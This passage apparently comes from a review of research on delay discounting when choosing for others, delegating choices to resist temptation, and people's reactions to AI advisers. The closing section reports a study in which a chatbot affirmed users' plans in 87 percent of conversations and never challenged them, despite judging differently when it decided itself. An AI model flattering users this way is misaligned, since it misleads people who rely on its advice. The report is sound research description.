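The adolescents did behave differently when their own interests competed with their friend's. They were least patient, at 0.52, when choosing between money for the friend now and more money for themselves later, which may reflect generosity more than impatience. In *Delay discounting in adolescence depends on whom you wait for*, adolescents took money for themselves now most often when the alternative was a later reward for a stranger. Neither result shows how patient people are when only the other person has something to gain.

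### Answering as the other person

*The role of empathy in choosing rewards from another's perspective* starts from much the same idea as the affect account, that people have trouble feeling what others feel, but predicts the opposite. O'Connell and colleagues argue that to value a later reward for someone else, people have to imagine how that person will feel when it comes. This is harder when they don't know the person well, so they should give less weight to that person's later rewards.

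The two accounts differ over which of the other person's feelings the chooser fails to grasp. If Ana can't feel how much Ben wants the $100 today, she should tend to wait for the $108 on his behalf. If she can't imagine how much he would enjoy the $108 next week, she should tend to take the $100.

O'Connell and colleagues had participants list people they knew in order of familiarity, and used the people ranked 4th and 43rd as the close and distant acquaintances. The 63 participants in the final sample then made hypothetical choices between smaller sums now and £100 after delays of one week to 18 months, first answering as each acquaintance would and then for themselves.

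Participants were most patient when they answered for themselves. Their measured patience was 24 percent lower when they answered as the distant acquaintance (p = 0.003) and 11 percent lower when they answered as the close one, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). People who scored higher on empathy questionnaires gave more patient answers for the distant acquaintance, with modest correlations of 0.22 and 0.31. Empathy was not related to how patient people were for themselves.

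O'Connell and colleagues told people to "put yourself in their shoes and imagine how they would respond." They explicitly did not ask for a decision that would benefit the other person, so a participant who thought an acquaintance was rash should have given rash answers. O'Connell and colleagues say this instruction probably explains why their results differ from those of Ziegler and Tunney, who asked what another person should do.

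The results may also have a simpler explanation than difficulty in imagining the future. Fedyk's participants thought other people were more present-biased than themselves, and anyone who believes that would give less patient answers when imitating somebody else. Nobody asked the acquaintances what they would have chosen, so the experiment can't show whether the answers were accurate. Everyone answered for themselves last, so practice or fatigue could have contributed to the gap.

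### Concern for other people's future

Coleman and DeSteno's *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* provides more direct evidence that sympathy fades with delay, from four experiments with 4,698 people. In the first, participants imagined a woman named Mary breaking her ankle while jogging, either that year or 25 years later. They felt less distressed about the later injury, by 0.23 standard deviations, but their estimates of how much it would hurt Mary were not significantly lower.

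The second experiment used breathing problems instead of the ankle and had similar results. In both experiments, people rated the later pain slightly lower, by about 0.15 standard deviations, so a small difference in expected pain may have gone undetected. But the difference in distress was larger, and a further experiment that asked only about pain found no difference.

In the third experiment, 2,448 people could each give up to $20 to a charity that reduces air pollution, knowing that the researchers would carry out five of the decisions. They offered an average of $10.50 when told the charity helped people alive today, and $9.89 when told it helped people living in 200 years.

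These results complicate the affect account, because Ben's future feelings may affect Ana even less than his present ones do. Suppose she gives Ben's feelings today half the weight she gives her own. If she gives his feelings next week the same half weight, she treats the two dates equally and waits for the $108. If she gives next week's feelings a weight of only 0.45, she acts as if β were 0.9. She then values the $108 like $97.20 today, so she takes the $100 for him.

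This could help explain why Albrecht and colleagues' participants showed present bias with a stranger's money, and why people sometimes spare others a tedious task today even if it means more work later. But the evidence is indirect, because Coleman and DeSteno studied suffering rather than rewards, and compared delays of 25 or 200 years with the present. They also didn't ask whether concern for others fades faster than concern for oneself, which determines whether people are more patient for others.

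The decline in empathy was also easy to reverse. In the fourth experiment, participants spent 30 seconds imagining Mary's facial expression and the sounds she made. Their empathy for her suffering 200 years from now then rose to about the level that other participants felt for her suffering today.

### How inconsistent answers can look like patience

The accounts so far assume that a change in choices reflects a change in how people value rewards. But people also make careless or arbitrary choices, and this response noise moves the share of later options towards 50 percent. If a person would normally choose the later option a certain percentage of the time, but answers a fraction r of the questions at random, then

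observed percentage = (1 − r) × normal percentage + r × 50

Suppose Ana answers carefully for herself but gives random answers to a fifth of the questions about Ben.

- If she normally picks the later option 30 percent of the time, she will pick it 34 percent of the time for Ben and look more patient.
- If she normally picks it 70 percent of the time, she will pick it 66 percent of the time for Ben and look less patient.
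- If she normally picks it 50 percent of the time, nothing changes.

The same carelessness can therefore produce opposite results, depending on how generous the later offers are. It also doesn't help Ben much, because Ana may make him wait a month for an extra dollar and then turn down an extra fifty dollars for a week's wait.

Vlaev, Wallace and colleagues (2017), in *Other People's Money*, analysed choices by 41 students in London, who decided for themselves and for other students in the room who were also deciding for them. One choice per student was carried out with real money. The students were mostly patient, choosing the later payment 80 percent of the time for themselves and 75 percent of the time for others.

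Vlaev and colleagues estimated noise with a standard formula:

P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × difference))

Here "difference" is how much more the later payment is worth to the chooser after discounting, and a higher s means that she more consistently takes the option she values more. The average s was 2.43 for people's own choices and 1.68 for choices made for others. At those values, someone who considers the later payment worth £1 more will mistakenly take the earlier one 8 percent of the time when choosing for herself and 16 percent of the time when choosing for somebody else.

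Earlier evidence often follows the same pattern. Both groups in Albrecht and colleagues' first study moved towards 50 percent when they chose for the stranger, and so did Wang and colleagues' prevention-focused students.

Regression to the mean could also explain the pattern in Albrecht and colleagues' data. The researchers grouped participants by how strongly they discounted, and a group selected for extreme scores tends to score closer to the average on a second measurement. The two groups might have moved closer together even if participants had answered for themselves both times.

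### Tracking what people look at

A preregistered experiment from 2026 tested the noise explanation directly. One hundred college students in China made the same 80 choices for themselves and for an anonymous stranger, in varying order and with a ten-minute break between the two sets. As in Albrecht and colleagues' study, the larger sum was 1 to 50 percent more than the smaller one and came two or four weeks after it. The researchers drew two students at random and paid out one of their choices from each set, so each choice had a 1 in 4,000 chance of being paid out.

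The screen showed two amounts and two delays, spaced so that students had to move their eyes to read each number. A camera recorded where they looked.

| | For self | For a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Later option chosen | 28.2% | 37.4% |
| Errors | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Share of the four numbers looked at | 72.6% | 71.0% |
| How systematic the search was (higher is more systematic) | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The researchers fitted one k to each student's choices for herself and another to her choices for the stranger, then counted any choice that contradicted the relevant k as an error. All four differences in the table were significant, but the evidence was much weaker for extra errors than for extra patience. Students also spent about 14 percent less time looking at the numbers when they chose for the stranger.

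The researchers then fitted a model in which attention shifts between money and delay while evidence builds up for one option, and the person chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold. A lower threshold means a hastier and more random choice, and students had lower thresholds when they chose for the stranger. They also chose the later option 9 percentage points more often for the stranger. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one effect runs through another variable, the lower threshold accounted for about 6 of those points. The remaining difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The researchers conclude that choosing for a stranger mainly makes people less consistent, rather than clearly changing how patient they are.

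The mediation result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and they estimated the thresholds from the same choices they were trying to explain. In their model, students' sensitivity to money and to time also differed when they chose for the stranger, so noise wasn't the only thing that changed. Two eye-movement measures, looking at fewer numbers and searching less systematically, together accounted for only about 6 percent of the difference in choices.

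Attention doesn't always drop when the money is for someone else. In Albrecht and colleagues' follow-up, volunteers had to press a button whenever the delay in weeks matched the amount in euros, and they responded about equally fast whether the money was for them or for the stranger. But the task gave them a reason to keep reading the numbers, and the students in the eye-tracking experiment had no such reason.

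### Is noise enough to explain the gap?

A rough calculation suggests that noise explains only part of the extra patience in the eye-tracking experiment. Suppose the students valued the stranger's money exactly as they valued their own, but answered an extra fraction r of the questions at random. To get from 28.2 to 37.4 percent,

(1 − r) × 28.2 + r × 50 = 37.4

This gives an r of 9.2/21.8, so about 42 percent of answers would have to be random. Half of those would contradict the student's k by chance, raising the error rate from 16.4 percent to about 31 percent. The actual error rate was 19.2 percent, which implies that only about 8 percent of answers were random. That would explain less than 2 points of the 9.2-point increase in the share of later choices.

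The calculation assumes that k stayed the same, but the researchers refitted k for the stranger, so some random answers may have changed the estimate of k instead of counting as errors. The noise also need not have been uniform. If all the random answers fell on questions where students would otherwise always have taken the sooner sum, 18 percent would be enough. Errors would then rise to about 26 percent if k stayed the same, which is still too many, but refitting k could have kept some of them from being counted. Noise may therefore have played a larger part than the calculation implies.

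The extra errors could also result from greater patience. A student who takes the sooner sum every time makes no errors, because a high enough k fits all her answers. If she is somewhat more patient for the stranger, some choices become close calls, and she will make a few that don't fit the k estimated for her. This would also explain why the students whose k fell most for the stranger tended to have the largest increase in errors.

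The same formula gives the amount of extra randomness that would explain the other results if noise were the only cause. The table includes a 2014 experiment by Chen and He, in which participants were much more patient when choosing for others.

| Study | Later option, for self | Later option, for another | Random answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albrecht and colleagues, strong discounters | 39% | 47% | 73% |
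| Albrecht and colleagues, moderate discounters | 67% | 63% | 24% |
| Chen and He | 24% | 43% | 73% |
| Vlaev and colleagues | 80% | 75% | 17% |
| Eye-tracking experiment | 28% | 37% | 42% |

All five results moved towards 50 percent, as the noise account predicts. But the account implies that people answered almost three-quarters of the questions at random, which is hard to believe. It also implies that the amount of noise differed greatly between the two groups in Albrecht and colleagues' study, although both did the same task.

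Vlaev and colleagues reject the idea that random choices explain their results, because random choosers would have picked the later payment about half the time rather than 75 percent of the time. This rules out completely random answers, but the results could be explained if only 17 percent of answers were random. A better argument against randomness is that their formula allows for noise and still produced a higher discount rate for choices made for others.

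One proposal is that people choose cautiously when they don't know what the recipient wants. The other student might hate waiting or be about to leave the country, so paying her early seems safer. The evidence offered is that the students whose choices for others were noisiest picked the later payment for others 68 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the rest. But the noise account also predicts this difference, because noisier choices should fall closer to 50 percent.

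If people mostly take the sooner sum for themselves, the caution explanation predicts that they will choose it even more often for a stranger, while the noise explanation predicts that they will choose it less often. The students in the eye-tracking experiment chose it less often for a stranger, which favours noise or a real increase in patience over caution. However, nobody was choosing for them in return, and Vlaev and colleagues think people become cautious because they are choosing for each other.

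Noise could also hide present bias in choices for others. If people answer at random both in advance and on the day, their two sets of answers will look more alike. But noise alone could explain Kölle and Wenner's result only if about 73 percent of the answers for others were random, which is very unlikely given how sensibly those answers followed the exchange rate.

A better test would tailor the offers to each person. An experimenter could find amounts at which Ana takes the later option half the time for herself, then ask her the same questions about Ben. If her answers for Ben were uniformly random, she would still take the later option about half the time, so a clear rise or fall would suggest that she values his waiting differently from her own. Asking some of the questions twice would also show how inconsistent she is, without relying on an estimate of k.

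## Handing a choice to another person to resist temptation

Someone who expects to drink too much at a party can give her car keys to a friend before she starts. The economist Thomas Schelling (1984), in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, listed this among the ways people control their own later behaviour, along with ordering lunch in advance, keeping no liquor in the house and throwing the keys into the dark. Giving the keys to a friend has one advantage over throwing them into the dark, which is that the friend can hand them to a sober driver if a guest falls ill.

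Few studies have directly tested whether people delegate in order to resist temptation. Studies of why people delegate mostly point to other motives, such as avoiding blame and saving effort.

### Whose side the friend should take

*The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) begins with the story of Ulysses, who has his crew tie him up so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The crew make good delegates because they row with wax in their ears and can't hear the song, much as Ben does not feel Ana's thirst.

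Schelling's later lecture, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), separated this problem from ordinary changes of mood. A traveller who knows he will want to watch the late film usually asks for a hotel room with a television. Schelling was interested in cases where the traveller asks for a room without one because he knows he will want to watch. He thought that people in these cases act as if two selves took turns in command. He therefore rejected, for these cases, economists' usual assumption that a person can weigh her present and future wishes evenly. He left open whether the two selves are real.

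The man who gave his friend the keys while sober now wants them back, and the friend has to decide which instruction to follow. Schelling thought people usually feel bound to the sober self, who asked for the promise and will want an explanation the next day. But he didn't think the earlier self was always right. A girl with anorexia may plan to eat less than she should, and some attempts to quit smoking may be so hopeless that giving in is better.

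He also doubted that anyone judges these cases neutrally. "I write only when I am awake," he observed, so the self that prefers to stay in bed has no say in the seemingly obvious judgment that a sleepy person should get up for work. Friends also have interests of their own, such as not sharing the road with a drunk driver.

Schelling's hardest case was Captain Ahab in a film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg with a hot iron to save his life, although he begs them not to. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. He then decided that the thanks prove little, since Ahab would give them when he no longer faced the iron. He concluded that he could not weigh an hour of agony against a longer life, even for himself, and that he was only taking sides when he supported the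 sailors. The same doubt applies to the long-run standard that O'Donoghue and Rabin favour, because setting β to 1 adopts the planner's preferences without proving that they are the right ones.

The law gives little support to a helper who tries to hold someone to an earlier choice. A health resort cannot stop a guest from leaving, even if she agreed in advance to be kept there, though she can arrange to pay nothing if it lets her leave early. Schelling traced this to the principle that a promise needs a recipient, who can always release the person who made it. Someone who makes a promise to herself can therefore release herself whenever she likes.

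Any delegate Ana can dismiss on the spot has the same weakness, because she can dismiss him when she is tempted. Schelling noted that the law mostly guards against impetuous decisions by imposing delays, and a notice period could do the same here. If Ana must wait a day to get control back, the $100 is no longer immediate, so she prefers the $108 and has no reason to dismiss Ben.

### Seeing the need in advance

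Ana will look for a delegate only if she expects to give in. If she is naive, she thinks she will choose the $108 anyway, so a delegate seems to offer her nothing and would limit her freedom.

People notice this problem more readily in others. In a classroom survey that Fedyk reported in a 2016 draft of *Asymmetric Naïveté*, 57 accounting students in San Francisco predicted when they or their classmates would choose a company for a project. On average, students expected to submit their own choice 22 days before the deadline and expected their classmates to submit theirs 9 days before. The actual average was 7 days. Of the students who made both predictions, 58 percent expected to finish before their average classmate and 12 percent expected to finish after.

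So Ben may see that Ana needs a delegate before she does. She may turn down his offer because she sees no need for it, even though she might readily agree that he needs a delegate.

More recent evidence suggests that people are partly aware of their own bias. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had people choose how many typing tasks to do at various wages over three days, and predict their own later choices. The participants' β for work was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the estimation method, but they made their predictions as if it were between 0.80 and 0.88. About three-quarters of them correctly foresaw the direction of their bias. They showed no clear present bias about money.

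It is unclear why these participants were more self-aware than Fedyk's. Fedyk's assumption that β was the same for work and money can't explain why that study found full naivety. Cerrone and colleagues, who estimated β separately for each, found that this assumption makes people look more sophisticated. Their main analysis covered only 80 people, after they excluded those with the most inconsistent answers.

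People who are only partly aware of their present bias may delegate the wrong choices. Suppose someone's β is 0.75 but she believes it is 0.84, and her δ is 1. She can have a treat worth 100 now or a better one later.

- She expects to give in if the later treat is worth less than 100/0.84, or 119.
- She will actually give in if it is worth less than 100/0.75, or 133.

If the later treat is worth 110, she foresees that she won't wait for it and might ask a friend to choose. If it is worth 125, she trusts herself to wait, but takes the treat now and loses 25. She therefore gets help only with the smaller mistakes.

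### When a delegate is worth having

Even a fully sophisticated person may not want a delegate, because he can make her wait on a day when waiting is wrong. Suppose Ana always takes the $100 when she decides for herself, while Ben always waits for the $108. On an ordinary day, Ben gains her planner 8. But on a fraction q of days she has an urgent need, such as overdue rent, that makes the $100 worth 120 to her. Ben can't see the need, so he waits and she loses 12. Her average gain from delegating is

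8(1 − q) − 12q = 8 − 20q

Delegating leaves her better off on average only if q, the share of her days that are urgent, is below 0.4. If a quarter of her days are urgent, she gains an average of 3 a day, but if half are, she loses an average of 2.

This calculation flatters Ben, because it assumes that Ana would always give in without him. If she would give in on only a share p of ordinary days, her gain is

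8p(1 − q) − 12q

With p at 0.5, delegating is worthwhile only if q is below 0.25. A naive person believes her p is zero, so she expects to lose by delegating if there is any chance of an urgent day.

Ben would be more useful if he could recognise an emergency. Asking Ana won't help much, because she has the same reason to say the money is urgent when she is tempted as when it really is urgent. He could ask for proof instead. If she can show him a bill on half of the urgent days and never on ordinary ones, and p is again 1, her gain becomes 8(1 − q) − 6q. Delegating then leaves her better off if q is below 0.57.

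In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied a more general version of this trade-off. A person divides her money between spending and saving. She wants some flexibility because she expects to learn more about her needs later, but she also wants to limit her options because she expects to be tempted to spend. The best set of options always requires her to save at least a minimum amount.

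For example, Ana could tell Ben to save at least $60 of every $100 and let her decide about the rest. She could deal with a small emergency without convincing him it was real, but she could never spend everything on a whim. Large emergencies would still be a problem, so the right minimum depends on how often they happen and how strongly she is tempted to spend.

Uncertainty can make commitment unattractive even to people who know they have a self-control problem. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?*, show that modest doubt about whether an action will be worthwhile quickly reduces the value of a contract that penalises people for not doing it. They cite David Laibson's earlier description of demand for commitment as a "hothouse flower" that survives only in special conditions. Uncertainty should be less of a problem with a human delegate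 than with a fixed contract, because the delegate can listen to reasons for changing the plan, but he can also be persuaded to let the person give in to temptation.

### Avoiding regret and effort

When people do hand over choices, they often want to escape responsibility. In eight experiments reported in *Delegating Decisions* (Steffel and Williams, 2017), people were more likely to delegate difficult choices, regardless of whether the choice was important or the other person was an expert. People worried about both being disappointed by the outcome and regretting their decision, but only the expected regret led directly to delegation.

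Delegating seems to reduce the blame people expect to feel. In a pilot study, 196 people imagined a choice between their fourth and fifth favourite ice cream flavours, and then imagined disliking the one they got. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own responsibility at 5.9 if they had chosen the flavour and 4.5 if they had let the server choose. Letting the server choose raised their rating of her responsibility from 1.7 to 3.3, which was still lower than their rating of their own.

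Regret and temptation should lead people to delegate different choices. People fear regret when they can't tell which option is better, as with two flavours they like about equally. Temptation is a problem when they know in advance which option they want but doubt that they will choose it. Someone who delegates to avoid regret also doesn't need a patient delegate, only one who will take the blame.

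People also delegate to avoid the effort of thinking. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) gave participants 18 small investment problems. For each one, participants could pay 25 cents to have their own choice carried out, or accept the choice of another participant, called Pat, for free. They knew only that Pat's choices were mostly the common ones.

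| What participants had to do to keep control | Gave up control |
|---|---|
| Let a choice they had already made stand | 31% |
| Choose again in a problem they had seen before | 46% |
| Choose for the first time | 55% |

The fee was the same in all three cases, so it can't explain the differences between them. It may explain part of the 31 percent, since some people would probably rather keep 25 cents than pay to choose for themselves. Having to think still had an effect in a further experiment where participants knew exactly what Pat would choose, so they were not just hoping that Pat knew better. They were also much less willing to give up control to somebody known for unusual choices.

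The investments differed in risk, and nobody had to choose between money now and more money later. The experiment therefore shows how easily people give up control when they have no temptation to resist. If choosing a savings plan takes an evening of reading, Ana may hand the choice to Ben because she is busy, and get a more patient choice without having sought one.

### Getting help to indulge

People can also use a helper to give in to temptation. Hagen, Krishna and McFerran, in *Outsourcing Responsibility for Indulgent Food Consumption to Prevent Negative Affect*, argue that people let others serve them unhealthy food so that they feel less responsible for eating it.

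In a pilot study, 301 people rated either a healthy food, such as fruit salad, or an unhealthy one, such as chocolate cake, on scales from 0 to 100. Expected guilt, shame and regret averaged 38 for the unhealthy foods and 15 for the healthy ones. The wish to avoid responsibility averaged 45 for the unhealthy foods and 35 for the healthy ones.

Hagen and colleagues then offered free drinks in three university seminars. Some students could have chocolate milk or eggnog, while others could have almond milk or a blueberry drink. Everyone could pour a drink or take a cup that somebody had already filled. In both this experiment and the laboratory ones, people preferred being served more strongly when the food or drink was unhealthy. The seminar result is weaker evidence than the number of students suggests, because everyone in a seminar saw the same kind of drink and the groups may have differed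 in other ways.

These people still chose what to eat or drink and handed over only the serving. But Hagen and colleagues cite earlier research by Erica Okada suggesting that people like indulgent options more when a friend chooses. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that letting a friend choose helps people resist temptation, especially since Laran found that people pick mostly indulgent snacks for their friends. Ana may ask Ben to order her dessert because she expects him to order the cake.

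### Self-control after delegating

Delegating one choice could make the next temptation harder to resist. Usta and Häubl (2010), in *Self-Regulatory Strength and Consumers' Relinquishment of Decision Control*, asked 53 students to hold down a keyboard key for as long as they could, before and after a decision between two hotels for an imaginary holiday. Some chose the hotel themselves, while others had to accept a travel agent's choice. The second group's endurance fell more, although they reported putting less effort into the decision.

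Usta and Häubl argue that people like to see themselves as free to choose, so giving up a choice threatens this self-image, and coping with the threat uses up a limited supply of self-control. In another of their experiments, the effect disappeared when people had a chance to affirm their belief in free will.

We can learn little about Ana and Ben from the hotel experiment, because the students had no say in whether to delegate. Losing a choice may feel quite different from asking a friend for help. Usta and Häubl found similar effects when people remembered decisions they had delegated, but remembering one is also different from asking for help with a present temptation.

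Large replications have also found little support for ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. A 23-laboratory project led by Martin Hagger and published in 2016 found an average effect close to zero. So did a 36-laboratory project published in 2021 and led by Kathleen Vohs, who had worked on some of the original studies. Neither project tested delegation, and the students' endurance may have fallen for some reason other than depletion. But without a reliable depletion effect, Usta and Häubl's results are a weak reason to avoid delegating.

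### Demand for limits

When researchers offer to limit people's choices, many accept. Across 31 studies that Carrera and colleagues reviewed, an average of 35 percent of participants accepted penalties for missing a goal, and 46 percent agreed to have some options removed. Researchers usually take this as evidence that people know about their present bias and want help with it.

Carrera and colleagues tested that interpretation with 1,292 members of a gym. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited the gym a minimum number of times in the next month. The conditional offer could never pay more, so the only good reason to take it was to push oneself to exercise. Sixty-four percent took it when the minimum was 8 visits, 49 percent when it was 12, and 32 percent when it was 16.

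The researchers also offered members $80 for going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 28 and 34 percent accepted. People who took one kind of contract were more likely to take the other, although no self-control problem would call for both. Carrera and colleagues think that some people misjudged what the contracts were worth or wanted to please the researchers.

They also gave some members information that made them more realistic about how often they would go. The share who took the contracts to exercise more then fell by 7 percentage points. It should have risen if people wanted the contracts because they were aware of their present bias.

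Accepting a contract was a poor sign of who needed help, but the members did seem to want it. On average, they valued each extra dollar of payment per visit at $0.55 to $1.40 more than they expected to earn from it. The information also made them willing to pay more to change their behaviour.

### Limits set by somebody else

People may like a limit less when someone else imposes it. In *An experiment on temptation and attitude towards paternalism*, Krawczyk and Woźny invited people to a free lunch of either a burger, which most found more tempting, or turkey, which they considered healthier. Participants decided whether to let another person choose between the two dishes or limit that person to one. They also decided how much to reward someone else for setting the menu they were given, chose a dish if they were free to, and said whether they wanted to fix their choice for a later session.

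Krawczyk and Woźny used the rewards to compare two theories of temptation. In the β–δ model, a person who wants the burger now should resent losing it, even if she would have agreed to the limit last week. Another theory, by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, holds that resisting temptation is itself unpleasant, so she may be grateful for the limit. It values a menu as

U = highest (u + v) on the menu − highest v on the menu

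Here u is how good a dish is for her by her own standards, and v is how tempting it is. Suppose the turkey has u = 10 and v = 0, and the burger has u = 6 and v = 3.

- If only turkey is available, the menu is worth 10 − 0 = 10.
- If both are available, she picks turkey, because 10 is more than 6 + 3, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7.
- If only the burger is available, the menu is worth 9 − 3 = 6.

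She eats turkey whether or not the burger is available, but she is better off when she doesn't have to resist the burger. The earlier calculation leaves out this reason to delegate. Ben can help Ana even on days when she would have waited without him, if she stops struggling once the decision is his.

A minority of Krawczyk and Woźny's participants limited their own future choices, a minority limited other people's, and a minority gave high rewards to people who had limited theirs. The three groups were largely the same people, which Krawczyk and Woźny take as support for the theory of unpleasant resistance. Hunger did not affect how many participants limited their own choices in advance.

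The gym study suggests another explanation for the overlap, which is that some people may accept almost any limit a researcher offers them and so appear in all three groups. Rewards are also an indirect measure of gratitude, since someone may reward a stranger for meaning well.

Earlier studies that Krawczyk and Woźny review had mixed results:

- People asked to commit to an early-morning session were about as willing to bind others as themselves, but the people who did one were not especially likely to do the other.
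- Participants generally punished others for restricting their choice of gambles, except when they knew that the gamble they had missed had failed.
- People choosing which websites would be available during a session usually removed unwanted ones for themselves but left other people more options.

The last result contrasts with Brimhall and colleagues' finding that people pick harsher contracts for strangers than for themselves. How people feel about a limit may depend on whether it looks like help with a goal or only a loss of options. If so, Ana may accept a limit from Ben more readily when she asked for it to reach a goal of her own.

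### Savings collectors and savings groups

Some people pay or trust others to keep money out of their reach. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) mentions the travelling deposit collectors of South Asia and Africa, who hold people's savings for them, and rotating savings groups, whose members pay into a pot and take turns receiving it. She treats both as long-standing signs that people want commitment.

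These arrangements are only partial examples of delegation, since a collector holds the money but does not decide when Ana should spend it. People may also use them for reasons other than resisting temptation. Carrera and colleagues note that some researchers attribute demand for restricted savings accounts to conflict within the household or a wish to keep money from relatives and friends. For example, a woman who gives her savings to a collector may worry less about her own temptation than about her brother asking for a loan.

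In her own experiment with a bank in the Philippines, John offered some low-income residents an account that required a fixed deposit every week or two. They chose their own penalty for missing a deposit. She offered others an account that only restricted withdrawals.

| | Regular deposits | Restricted withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the account when offered it | 27% | 42% |
| Increase in average bank savings from the offer | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |

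The increases include people who turned the accounts down. But 55 percent of those who opened the account with regular deposits broke their agreement and lost 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of them defaulted immediately after opening it, so few defaulters had saved more in the meantime.

Among people with similar present bias, those who were more aware of it were less likely to open an account. When they did open the account with regular deposits, they chose larger penalties and defaulted less. John thinks they realized that a small penalty would not stop them from defaulting. Someone aware of her own present bias may likewise refuse to give her keys to a friend who always gives them back.

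None of these studies shows people handing a tempting decision to another person because they expect to give in. Kölle and Wenner found less present bias when people scheduled someone else's work, but participants could not choose to have someone else schedule theirs. Kölle and Wenner could have asked participants in week 1 whether they wanted another person to make their week 2 decision, and how many extra tasks they would do to arrange it. They could also have offered both a patient proxy and one known for putting work off, to see how many people would hand the decision to anyone.

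## Experiments on how people respond to AI advisers and delegates

Ana could let an AI system, instead of Ben, choose between $100 today and $108 next week. No published experiment appears to have measured how patient people are when an AI makes the choice. If distance makes people patient, an AI might seem like the most patient delegate, since software seems more remote from Ana than any friend. However, "distance" can mean several things here, and experiments on them have found different effects. People became less patient while waiting for advice from an AI. People who instructed an agent in advance often behaved more fairly, though other delegation experiments found more cheating.

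### Three kinds of distance

- How remote the AI feels to Ana. This can affect whether she trusts it or delegates to it, and perhaps how she chooses while she is dealing with it.
- How remote Ana's cravings are from the AI. It does not get thirsty, so her thirst has no direct pull on it. This can affect the AI's choices but not hers.
- How far ahead Ana gives her instructions. If she gives them a month before either payment, β cancels out and she asks for the $108.

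Ana can have any of these without the others. If she tells an AI agent to get her the money now, the agent feels no temptation but still carries out the doer's instruction. If she sets up a standing order at her bank a month ahead, she gets the planner's choice without any AI.

Construal level theory links distance to abstract thinking. The relevant distance here is how far the chooser feels from the person who gets the reward. When Ana instructs an AI to choose for her, she still gets the $100, so the reward is no more distant even if the AI seems alien to her.

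People seem to see AI differently from another person. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports two studies in which participants consistently judged that AI decides by reason and humans by emotion. Research Outreach's *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2020) reports that people also tend to cooperate less with machines than with humans. Neither finding shows that an AI makes its user more patient.

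### Waiting for an AI's advice

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI*, found that people were less patient when they believed their adviser was an AI. Delays felt longer to them, although the paper's title suggests the opposite.

In the first experiment described in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026), participants imagined booking a holiday with either a human travel specialist or a chatbot. Everyone waited 20 seconds for a reply. Before seeing any holidays, they chose between a $30 rebate immediately and a $35 rebate in four weeks. Those waiting for the chatbot chose the $30 significantly more often, and four weeks felt further away to them.

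Petrova gives the direction of this effect but not its size, and a modest change in felt time would change the choices only of people who were already close to indifferent. For someone with a k of 0.0055 per day, $35 in 28 days is worth 35/1.154, or $30.33, so she waits. If the four weeks feel like 32 days, it is worth 35/1.176, or $29.76, and she takes the $30. A change of that size would alter the choice only for people with a k between about 0.0052 and 0.0060.

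Li and colleagues' explanation is that people associate AI with fast processing. Thinking about speed makes an internal clock run faster while they wait for the reply, so more time seems to pass, and the delay before the reward seems longer too. Three changes to the experiment removed the effect:

- Participants read that the AI took extra time over its analysis to give a better recommendation.
- The reply came at once. When participants asked for investment advice, the AI made them less patient after a 15-second wait but not after an instant reply.
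- The delay appeared as a date. A phone rebate due in "one month" produced the effect, but one due on "October 17" did not.

The instant replies count against the idea that the AI's remoteness caused the impatience, since an AI is no less remote when it answers quickly. Remoteness should also have had the opposite effect. In Maglio and colleagues' experiments, distance made time feel shorter, so if an AI worked like a distant person, four weeks should have felt shorter too.

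The internal-clock explanation is weakest when extended from seconds to weeks. A fast clock could explain why 20 seconds feels long, but participants in the experiment did not live through the four weeks before choosing. In *Quantifying the contribution of individual variation in timing to delay-discounting*, Lukinova and Erlich (2021) gave 50 students timing tasks and choices about delays of seconds and of days. They concluded that differences in people's sense of time contributed very little to these choices. They compared individuals and did not try to speed up anyone's clock, so this is only indirect evidence against Li and colleagues.

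"Impatient" also doesn't describe all the results. In another experiment, participants chose between two food assistance programmes, one paying a larger weekly sum for nine weeks and the other a smaller weekly sum for fifteen. Those dealing with an AI leaned towards the fifteen-week programme, which paid more of the money later. When choosing between car loans, they preferred shorter loans with higher monthly payments, as a patient borrower would. These results would make sense together if dealing with an AI makes every period feel longer, so that people avoid a long wait or a long debt but welcome a long run of benefits.

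Li and colleagues also compared car loans arranged through LendingTree, a website that uses an algorithm to select offers, with loans across the industry in the third quarter of 2022. After adjusting for credit scores, they found that LendingTree's customers had shorter loans. This is weak evidence, because people who shop for loans online may be more sensitive to price or more eager to pay off their debts.

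In all of these cases the user still made the choice. The holiday chatbot gave no opinion on the rebate, which participants chose before its recommendations arrived. An AI delegate with authority over the rebate could have taken the $35 however long the four weeks felt to its user. The remedy seems easy for advisers, who could answer quickly or tell Ana the date the $108 will arrive.

### Trusting an adviser without following it

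Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested whether an AI's advice changes what people do with money. Participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without discussing it.

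Participants rated the chatbot almost one standard deviation higher than the human advisers for both rationality and trustworthiness. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no conversation, and none of the differences between these amounts was significant.

One reason may be that the chatbot mostly went along with people. It affirmed what they planned to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and never challenged them outright. When the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested.

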